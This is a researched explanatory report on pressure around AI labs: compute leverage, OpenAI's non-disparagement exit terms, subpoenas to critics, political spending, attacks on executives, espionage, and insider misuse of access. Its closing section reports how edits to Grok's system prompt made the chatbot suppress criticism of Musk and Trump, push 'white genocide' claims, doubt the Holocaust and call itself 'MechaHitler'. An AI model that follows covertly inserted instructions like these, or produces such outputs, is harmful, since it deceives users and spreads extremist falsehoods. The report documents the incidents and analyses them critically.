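Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic would need nine months to replace SpaceX's capacity and earns $2 billion a month from it. With three months' notice, Anthropic would lose its margin of $750 million a month for six months, or $4.5 billion in total. If SpaceX were certain to withdraw the capacity if Anthropic refused a demand, and certain not to if it complied, Anthropic would do better to accept any demand that cost it less than $4.5 billion. Six months' notice would halve the loss, and nine would eliminate it. The real harm could be greater because this estimate leaves out customers who leave during the gap and never return.

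Cutting Anthropic off would also lose SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until it found another tenant, which makes a threat to do so less believable. But SpaceX trains its own models and, unlike an ordinary landlord, could use some of the chips itself. Anthropic also rents computing from Amazon and Google, so losing SpaceX would reduce its service but not end it.

No evidence has emerged that SpaceX has used the exit clause to demand anything. SpaceX would be bargaining hard if it used the clause to get a higher rent, but using it to change what Claude says about Musk would raise the blackmail problem. Cutting off the service without the agreed notice until Anthropic gave in would be coercion, unless the contract contains the condition Musk described and Anthropic had triggered it.

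## How have AI companies put pressure on employees and critics?

Employees and small campaign groups have much less money to resist an AI lab than a rival or a cloud company does. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised not to disparage the company. In 2025, it sent legal demands to nonprofits that had criticised it. AI industry investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, have also funded election campaigns against politicians who want to regulate AI.

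### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, and many earned more from it than from their salaries. The equity consisted of units in a holding company, which employees earned gradually as they worked. They could sell these vested units only when OpenAI arranged a sale.

The paperwork employees signed on joining required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested units. A general release usually means a promise not to sue over past events, so few employees gave this requirement much thought. They saw the actual terms only when they resigned.

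A set of exit papers from OpenAI (2024) shows that those terms went beyond a promise not to sue. Clause 14 forbids the departing employee from making disparaging or derogatory statements to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". It has no end date and no exception for true criticism. Clause 10 requires the employee to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. Clause 11 lets OpenAI take back the units if it proves the employee broke either promise. Disputes go to private arbitration instead of open court.

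The release still allowed former employees to give information to government agencies, obey court orders and use their rights under labour law. A former researcher could therefore take a safety concern to a regulator, but she risked her savings if she took it to a newspaper.

OpenAI also pressed people to sign quickly. In two cases reviewed by the news site Vox, the documents expired after seven days, according to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. OpenAI resisted when at least two employees asked for more time, and told one of them that not signing "could impact your equity", according to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024). When another employee hired a lawyer and declined to sign, the company stopped talking about cancelling his units and said it could prevent him from selling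 them, which was nearly as bad for him because units he could never sell would be worth little.

Most departing employees signed, and the compliance rule, *C* < (*p* − *q*)*H*, may explain why. Suppose, for illustration, that an employee holds units worth $2 million and thinks she has a 30% chance of losing them if she refuses to sign and a 5% chance if she signs. Signing reduces her expected loss by $500,000, so she should sign unless the freedom to criticise OpenAI is worth more than that to her. Few people would pay that much, especially when their criticism would mostly benefit the public.

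OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested units, so the real chance of losing them may have been close to zero. But the secrecy clause made it hard for departing employees to learn this from one another. OpenAI could also reclaim the units of people who had signed, even years later, if they spoke out.

Under the entitlement test, this was coercion if the joining contract entitled staff to keep their units in return for an ordinary waiver of claims. That is the more natural reading, because if "general release" could mean any document OpenAI chose to write, employees would have kept their pay only if the company let them. OpenAI could answer that staff had agreed to sign a release and that many companies put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. But those agreements normally give departing employees extra money in return for silence, whereas OpenAI offered them only what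 they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

### How the terms came out

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign the agreement when he left in spring 2024. He thought he was giving up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. In mid-May Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superintelligent systems, also resigned, and outsiders wondered why former employees said so little about the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox published an explanation on 17 May, writing that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it (quoted in Willison, 2024).

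Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Four days later Vox published company documents, including one Altman had signed in April 2023 that gave the holding company broad power to take back former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concludes that the documents suggest Altman did know.

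Altman's signature proves that he approved a document containing the power, but it doesn't prove that he had read the clause or knew how his staff were using it. His denial is still harder to believe because he signed, and because other senior executives signed exit papers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised to staff for language that had been standard since 2019 and said his team had caught the problem about a month earlier.

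On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and to release people who had already agreed to it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI still controlled sales of units, but CNBC reported in June that the company would let current and former employees take part in those sales on equal terms.

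The day before OpenAI's letter, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who had quit the company, posted that it needed to improve its decision-making, accountability and transparency, according to Gizmodo. In June Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter from current and former AI staff who said that their agreements kept them from telling the public more. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the specific accusations thin and suggested that those agreements might be the reason. It is also possible that there was little to tell, and labs have a legitimate interest in keeping their technical secrets.

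In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, which is some reason for caution. However, much of his savings was still in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won. OpenAI did not respond directly to his claim about Altman.

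### Did other labs do the same?

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that the company had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, and that some agreements hadn't made clear whether people could say they had signed one. He said Anthropic had never tied the clauses to vested equity, was removing them, and would not enforce them against anyone who raised a safety concern.

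Meta has enforced such a clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, signed a severance agreement in 2017 and published a critical memoir in March 2025. Meta called the book false and persuaded a private arbitrator to bar her from promoting it while the dispute continued. The order didn't bind her publisher, and the book became a bestseller. The book is mainly about Facebook's conduct, not frontier AI, but the case shows what OpenAI could have attempted with its own arbitration clause.

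Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at xAI, said in February 2025 that he had resigned because the company told him to delete a social media post or lose his job. The post was his personal ranking of AI models' coding ability, which placed xAI's unreleased Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's models. By his account, xAI considered the post a leak of confidential information, though Musk had already talked about Grok 3 in public. An employer may discipline someone for a real leak, so whether xAI's demand was improper depends on whether the post revealed anything confidential.

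*How to Stay Healthy and Well*, an online guide for people in conflict with a lab, alleges that the leader of a frontier lab told its author that other people might do unpredictable things to them out of love for his company. The guide also claims that large law firms turned the author down because an executive had consulted each one first, creating a conflict of interest. It names neither the lab nor the leader, so nobody can check the story or answer it. Big companies routinely consult many law firms, which could have created the same conflicts.

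### The subpoenas to nonprofits

NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode, The Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. In American civil lawsuits, lawyers for either side can issue one without asking a judge, who normally gets involved only if the recipient objects.

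Encode campaigns for AI regulation and had helped draft SB 53, a California law that requires labs to disclose more about safety. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. Calvin says a sheriff's officer brought the papers to his home. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI wanted to know who funded Encode and whether it had dealt with Musk. Calvin says the company also demanded his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees.

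The Midas Project is a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee. In June 2025 it helped compile "The OpenAI Files", which Nolan (2025) describes as a collection of legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts that questioned OpenAI's leadership and safety culture. On the evening of 19 August, Johnston's roommate texted him that a man was at their door with legal documents, according to Field (2025) in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Johnston says OpenAI demanded all his organisation's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other campaign groups.

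The recipients say the subpoenas harmed them in several ways. Johnston says insurers refused to cover The Midas Project after reading news coverage of its subpoena, and he suggested that making a group uninsurable could restrict its speech as effectively as frightening it. The insurers made that decision, and there is no evidence that OpenAI foresaw it. Answering such a broad demand would also have taken up much of a one-person organisation's time. The San Francisco Foundation, which received its subpoena after leading a petition to California's attorney general about OpenAI's restructuring, was among the groups that suspected OpenAI of trying to slow down legal challenges.

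Kwon replied that OpenAI was looking for links between its critics and its competitors. Encode had supported Musk's side early in the lawsuit, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode had a conflict of interest. He added that sheriffs commonly deliver subpoenas, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only suggested ways to bring it into line with other standards. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the public should know whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors", according to The Decoder. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* relays reporting that OpenAI's leaders suspected Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as well as Musk.

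Kwon's defence justifies some of the questions much better than others. OpenAI was accusing Musk of a campaign of harassment, so it had good reason to ask whether he had paid for attacks by supposedly independent groups. The suspicion seems weaker for The Midas Project, which had criticised Musk's running of xAI even more harshly than it had criticised OpenAI. Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him if it had simply asked. OpenAI would have learned a great deal about its critics, but little about Musk's money, from a list of every journalist Johnston had spoken to.

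Litigators often demand too much and expect to negotiate, so the subpoenas' breadth alone doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, Johnston noted that they arrived shortly before the attorneys general of California and Delaware were due to decide on OpenAI's restructuring, which they approved with conditions that October. But OpenAI was also gathering evidence for a trial the following spring, so the timing doesn't prove intent either. Internal messages about why the company chose these recipients and questions would be much better evidence, but none have become public.

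A court did not necessarily approve the questions in OpenAI's subpoenas. Calvin says Encode refused in writing to hand over its private communications and OpenAI never replied, so no judge had to rule on that demand. He also says the magistrate judge in Musk's case had criticised OpenAI's general approach to gathering evidence. If a company frightens a critic with a demand and then lets it lapse, it never has to defend the demand before a judge.

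Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote "this doesn't seem great" and said he might be risking his whole career by doing so. He thought Musk really was out to get the company, but warned against tactics that would make it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". thezvi's *OpenAI #15* quotes Steven Adler, a former employee, who suspected that almost nobody at OpenAI knew about the subpoenas.

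The charge against OpenAI is intimidation rather than coercion, because no one has produced a message in which the company offered to drop a subpoena if a group stopped criticising it.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave his own money. It favours light regulation and a single national framework instead of separate state laws.

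Its best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. The network had spent $1.95 million on ads against him by March, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, and about $8 million by the end. Some ads attacked him over his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for immigration enforcement, rather than over AI.

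Groups that favour stricter AI safety rules, including the Anthropic-backed Public First Action, spent $19 million to help Bores, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). On 23 June he lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher received no large sums from AI groups, but a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support him.

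NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counts the result among Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race, though the network did not celebrate it. Calvin argues that the network's attacks helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before they began and lost by a few thousand votes, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Calvin is an ally of Bores on regulation, and he leaves out the $19 million. With so much money on both sides and a well-funded winner, nobody can say what the $8 million achieved.

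Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the primary did not replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent. He told both groups of AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

Leading the Future's defenders can argue that the campaign was lawful persuasion. American law lets people spend money to urge voters to reject a candidate, and voters were free to ignore the ads. Under the entitlement test, the campaign wasn't coercion, because no politician is entitled to an unopposed election. After the vote, the network said it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

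Newsday (2026) reports that Bores described the campaign as a warning and said it would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, gave that view some support when he told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". In his account, Leading the Future is signaling that anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry's input will become a target. Public First Action is signaling that such a person can count on its help.

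These descriptions are compatible, since the same ad can persuade voters in Manhattan and worry a legislator in another state. The spending and the result are on record, but the intention to warn others is an inference, though a reasonable one, from the choice of target and from what observers like Kovacevich know of the business. Lasher supported the same law without becoming the network's target, which suggests that legislators risk more by leading on regulation than by voting for it.

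### What would show that critics fell silent?

People whom pressure failed to stop are the easiest to hear from. Calvin and Johnston spoke publicly about their subpoenas, and SB 53 became law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, criticised AI super PACs in his campaign and won a state senate primary the same day Bores lost. A researcher who signed an agreement and kept quiet, or a legislator who was deterred from introducing a bill, would not appear in these accounts.

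OpenAI's exit agreements offer the best chance of measuring how much pressure silences people, because most of the restrictions ended on a known date. If the agreements had silenced people, criticism from those whom OpenAI released on 23 May 2024 should have increased more than criticism from those who had never signed. Public statements alone can't settle this, because Leike had already said several days before the release that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the scandal gave everyone more reason to talk. Dated drafts that people had withheld, or testimony about what they would have said earlier, would be stronger evidence.

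If the subpoenas silenced anyone, it may have been the nonprofits' sources. A former employee who learns that OpenAI has demanded a watchdog's correspondence may stop writing to the watchdog, even if it hands over nothing. Johnston and Calvin could report whether their sources withdrew, and other groups could say whether fear of a subpoena made them drop a campaign or drove away a donor.

A researcher could compare how many AI bills legislators introduced, weakened or abandoned before and after the attacks on Bores, and check whether those facing a competitive election retreated more than those in safe seats. The comparison would have to allow for the White House's campaign against state AI laws, which began before the primary. Emails in which legislators said they dropped a bill because of the ads would be more direct evidence.

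## How exposed are AI staff to violence, blackmail and foreign recruitment?

OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees' savings at risk. Some people in the AI industry have also had reason to fear for their lives, and labs warn staff that spies may try to bribe, befriend or seduce them. The violence reported so far seems to come from people who want to stop AI, while spies want labs to keep developing AI that they can steal.

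### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on Friday 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. It briefly set a security gate on fire before guards put out the flames, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

Police say the same man reached OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, less than an hour later. He allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Officers arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) reports that he was carrying incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document titled "Your Last Warning".

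Prosecutors say the document called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, and gave names and addresses for several of them. They say Moreno-Gama also admitted in it that he had tried to kill Altman, and asked others to join him. He also wrote of "our impending extinction", according to court papers quoted in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

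He faces federal and state prosecutions. The federal charges are destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. (Federal law counts a firebomb as a firearm.) California has charged him with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, as Fox News' *Suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail plot cries meltdown, not attempted murder* reports. The state also alleges attempted arson and criminal threats, and he could get between 19 years and life on the state charges combined. He pleaded not guilty to them on 5 May.

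His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She says he was in a mental health crisis and did not want to hurt anyone. WTOP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that she suggested prosecutors were trying to please Altman. The FBI's acting head in San Francisco called the attack planned and targeted. Both descriptions could be partly true, since a person can plan a journey from Texas while seriously ill. But the document, if he wrote it, is hard to reconcile with the claim that he meant no harm.

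At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment. Ward said the defence was not seeking diversion for now. She attributed his actions to acute psychosis, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

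### Other incidents, and the trouble with counting threats

In November 2025, before the firebombing, OpenAI employees had to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack people at the company's San Francisco offices (Nolan, 2026, *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*). Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over a gunshot near Altman's property. Nolan wrote that week that it was unclear whether the shot was connected to Altman.

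Disputes over data centres have also endangered people who have never worked for a lab. On 6 April someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a local data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) cites a prediction by the researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage that attackers will turn to unprotected local officials as technology executives improve their security. The Gibson shooting is not a good test of this prediction, because it came four days before the attack on Altman. But the same reasoning applies to ordinary researchers at a lab, who go home without the guards a chief executive has.

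It is uncertain how fast threats are growing. Rory Moran, who runs executive protection at United Security, told AFP that he had seen "a clear uptick" in recent months (Taipei Times, *When AI panic becomes violent*, 2026). He gave no figures, and his company sells protection, so it benefits if people believe threats are rising. The Soufan Center, a research organisation that studies extremism, has less to gain from reporting an increase. It found that violent comments were a small but growing part of the anti-AI material it sampled, and that most of the threats were against data centres rather than people. It didn't publish numbers either. A useful count would have to use the same method every month and separate a stranger's angry post from a message sent to somebody's home.

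### Do warnings about extinction encourage violence?

Some commentators blamed the attack on people who warn that AI could kill everyone. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of such warnings, said talk of extinction had radicalised Moreno-Gama and was radicalising "the most vulnerable individuals". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the rhetoric of people who want to pause or stop AI was "out of control" and had always had the potential to cause violence.

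According to the Soufan Center, Moreno-Gama had joined a group that wants to pause AI development until it is safe, and had posted regularly on its Discord chat server. The group and many other organisations that worry about AI distanced themselves from the attack and from violent protest. Two of the best-known, Pause AI and Stop AI, feared that the public would associate them with the attacks. Valerie Sizemore, a co-founder of Stop AI, said Moreno-Gama had once asked on the group's server whether he could discuss violence against AI founders. The moderators told him he would be banned for it, and he never came back.

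Some evidence supports Weiss-Blatt's view. The Soufan Center traces Moreno-Gama's online posts from an interest in AI safety to a fear of extinction and then to praise for martyrdom, so that fear probably influenced his choice of target. But if Ward is right about the psychosis, the illness may explain why he acted when so many others with the same belief have not. The note in Indianapolis was about data centres, so a ban on talk of extinction would not have protected Gibson.

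Critics of the campaigners also have to consider the labs, whose executives have spent years telling the public that their products might be catastrophic. Altman suggested that a hostile New Yorker profile might have contributed to the attack, but he wrote in the same post that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". If the danger is real, people need to hear about it, and some of them will be unwell. Speakers can still avoid calling individuals murderers or hinting that killing them would be excusable. On the available accounts, Stop AI's moderators did the right thing, though warning the police as well might have done more good.

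### What did the attackers want?

The evidence so far suggests that the violence was meant to stop AI rather than to gain influence over it. None of the reports about these incidents mentions a demand for model weights, access or a change in how a model behaves.

Killing a chief executive cannot coerce the victim, who can no longer comply, but the document found on Moreno-Gama was closer to a threat against everyone else on its list. Its title suggests that they had a chance to change course. He also wrote to Altman that if Altman survived "by some miracle", he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. The document was certainly intimidation, but it was a poor way to compel anyone to act, because its targets could not know what would satisfy the author, let alone a stranger who took up his cause. The US attorney in San Francisco said prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic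 terrorism if the evidence showed that it was meant to change policy or to coerce officials. Neither of the federal charges announced that day depends on such a motive.

Someone who wanted to control a lab rather than damage it would need it to keep running and would have good reason to make threats in private. An engineer who gave in would also want to keep it quiet, having committed a crime. Because successful blackmail usually goes unreported, unlike firebombings, news reports are a poor guide to how common each is.

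### Bribes, threats and planted employees

The RAND Corporation's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways an attacker could try to steal a model. Many are purely technical, but in a few the attacker bribes or extorts an employee, or gets his own candidate hired.

**Bribery** is open to anyone with money, including rival companies, criminals and states. It differs from coercion because an employee who refuses is no worse off. How much a briber must pay depends on what the employee could lose. Suppose an engineer would forfeit $10 million in unvested equity if the lab caught her, and she puts the chance of that at 20%. The bribe would have to exceed $2 million to cover her expected loss of equity, and be larger still to make up for the risk of prison and a guilty conscience. A state could afford that, but most criminals would look for someone who would accept less. OpenAI tells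 staff to wipe their whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaners or kitchen workers, according to *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

The clearest example of a foreign state paying an employee is the case of Ahmad Abouammo, who worked at Twitter and was convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he received hundreds of thousands of dollars for private information about users linked to criticism of the kingdom. The case is relevant to AI labs because they store their users' conversations, which some governments may want more than model weights.

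**Extortion** requires something to threaten, and a criminal or a rival could threaten to expose an affair or a debt. A state can also threaten relatives within its reach. China, which already controls whether some AI executives' families may travel, would be able to do this. Under the compliance rule, *C* < (*p* − *q*)*H*, giving in to blackmail offers little protection because the blackmailer still knows the secret, though victims may be too frightened to notice this. An engineer who hands over a file also gives him a second, worse secret to expose, so the threatened harm (*H*) grows and the chance of suffering it despite complying (*q*) stays high. She would usually do better to report the first approach, provided she trusts her employer not to punish her for what it learns.

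OpenAI has trained employees to watch for "honey pots", agents who use sex or romance to get close to a target. It has also described a stranger who turns up at a playground with a child, befriends an employee and asks about work. These are training scenarios, and nobody has said that they happened at OpenAI. Employees at Anthropic and Google have had similar warnings. Randy Watt, who runs a threat-assessment company, told the Journal that spies may look for personal secrets to use as blackmail, but he named no case.

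**Planted employees** suit a patient attacker, usually a state, that can supply a false identity or send a real graduate with hidden instructions. The evidence for this method is more direct. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the papers for its stock-market listing in November 2026, wrote that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and would probably continue to. Anthropic also warned in the filing that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. That warning is weak evidence, because companies use such filings to list everything that might go wrong. The statement about false identities is stronger because it describes past events, and a company can be liable for misstating those to investors. It still doesn't establish that any of the applicants got a job, or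 that they were spies. American prosecutors, for example, have charged North Koreans with taking remote jobs under false names largely to earn wages for their government.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI. The department alleges that he hid an audio recorder in toilet paper behind a television in a conference room that executives used. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, a court filing says he also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The filing also says he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture in the kingdom.

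If the allegations are true, Alfozan used a trusted position to spy on a frontier lab. But they don't establish that a state recruited him, that the royal knew about the recorder, or that the royal was acting for the Saudi government. Offering an engineer a job is legal, and AI companies routinely recruit from one another. NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* notes that prosecutors have charged Alfozan only under a federal recording law, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, and not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character". The reports mention no threat against him, so on present evidence this is not a blackmail case.

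Others are sure there is more to find. Watt said that one arrest means "half a dozen" others, and Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, has said he is 90% certain that spies are inside the big labs. Watt sells security advice, and neither man has offered public proof. Still, their suspicion is reasonable, because a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, was convicted in January of stealing AI secrets for China. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, called the protection of AI secrets one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, and OpenAI says it is among the most targeted organisations in the world. The labs' hiring is more persuasive than these statements. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff.

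The number of employees worth recruiting depends on how much each can see. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that anyone with access to its code could look at the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Staff had complained about this for years, and some concluded that management put keeping up with competitors first. OpenAI replied that it stores much of its most sensitive work separately, with restricted access, and that the shared code does not include the model weights. If so, a spy who recruited a typical engineer would not get the model but might learn a lot about how to build one.

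Foreign staff are in the most awkward position. The leading labs employ many of them, and China supplies much of the best talent. Several Trump administration officials have called employing Chinese nationals a security weakness and alleged that some share secrets with Beijing. An employee with parents in China may be easier to threaten, but she would be the victim, and she is less likely to ask her employer for help if it already suspects her.

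## What have insiders and executives done with privileged access?

Insiders can misuse their access to frontier AI systems even when no foreign recruiter or blackmailer is involved. In the best-known cases, someone at xAI rewrote a chatbot's instructions, an intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged training runs, and a Google engineer copied trade secrets. Elon Musk, a chief executive, also moved scarce chips from one of his companies to others. Outsiders noticed one of the chatbot changes within hours, while Google took 19 months to discover most of what its engineer had copied.

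### Grok in February 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers questions in public on the social network X. Musk, who controls both businesses, has promoted it as "maximally truth-seeking". An edit to its system prompt reaches all its users at once.

On 23 February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and found an instruction in its displayed reasoning to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok had recently been naming both men as leading sources of false information on the site. Newsday (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and had added it without asking anyone for confirmation. He said that the employee had come from OpenAI, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI had removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

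If Babuschkin was right, a single employee could change what Grok said about the company's owner without anyone's approval. His account is plausible, since staff often guess at what would please the boss. But a company would probably give the same explanation if the order had come from above, and no edit log or internal message that would show which happened has become public.

Removing the instruction may not have undone its effect. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests in April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected xAI of also steering Grok in other ways, such as further training. When someone called for more openness about such methods, Babuschkin replied "Good point". Routine updates could also have softened the answers. The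 softening didn't last, and by July Grok had again called Musk "the top misinformation spreader on X".

### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

Someone changed Grok's prompt again at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service's new name. Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, documented the pattern that day. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and received a paragraph about attacks on white farmers.

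Grok's replies about "white genocide" had stopped by Thursday, and X deleted many of them. Late that evening, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's policies and values. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the statement, in which xAI admitted that the change had "circumvented" its code review process for prompts. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

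xAI did not name the person responsible, and no public evidence settles who ordered the change. Musk, who was born in South Africa, has often made similar claims, and did so again that week as the Trump administration brought in a first group of white South African refugees. His interest in the subject fits an order from him. It fits equally well with an employee who wanted to please him, or one who wanted to embarrass him. Grok told some users that it had instructions to treat the genocide as real, but chatbots often invent explanations for their own behaviour. The edit history and the messages sent that night would be much better evidence, and xAI has them.

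The word "unauthorized" is also ambiguous at a company with one dominant owner. It could mean that Musk knew nothing about the change, or that someone carried out his wishes without following the company's procedure.

Golbeck inferred that someone had written the response into Grok's instructions, because a chatbot's answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points. She also thought that person had made a mistake that caused the response to appear far more often than intended. If she was right, outsiders caught the change so quickly because of that mistake. If the response had appeared only when people asked about South Africa, it would have looked like Grok's opinion, and the instruction might have stayed in place for months.

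The change may also have had side effects. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives" had affected Grok's answers on a subject the instruction's author never had in mind. But the approved prompt, which xAI published that Thursday, also included instructions to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". These instructions could therefore have contributed as much as the unauthorised one.

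### July 2025, when xAI changed Grok openly

In July xAI itself changed Grok's instructions. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. On Friday 4 July he announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". In an update that weekend, xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it had good evidence for them, and to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports.

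By Tuesday, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" and recommending Adolf Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate". It also attacked a stranger over her supposedly Jewish surname. That day, xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims from Grok's system prompt, and Grok stopped posting text for a time. Turkey blocked some access to the chatbot.

xAI apologised on 12 July and gave a more technical explanation. It said an update to code that ran before the main model had been live for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of the posts it was answering, which led it to copy extremists. This could explain why the worst replies came on Tuesday rather than over the weekend, although the new prompt may have made them more likely. Publishing the prompt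 let outsiders read the weekend's instructions, but not the code that xAI blamed.

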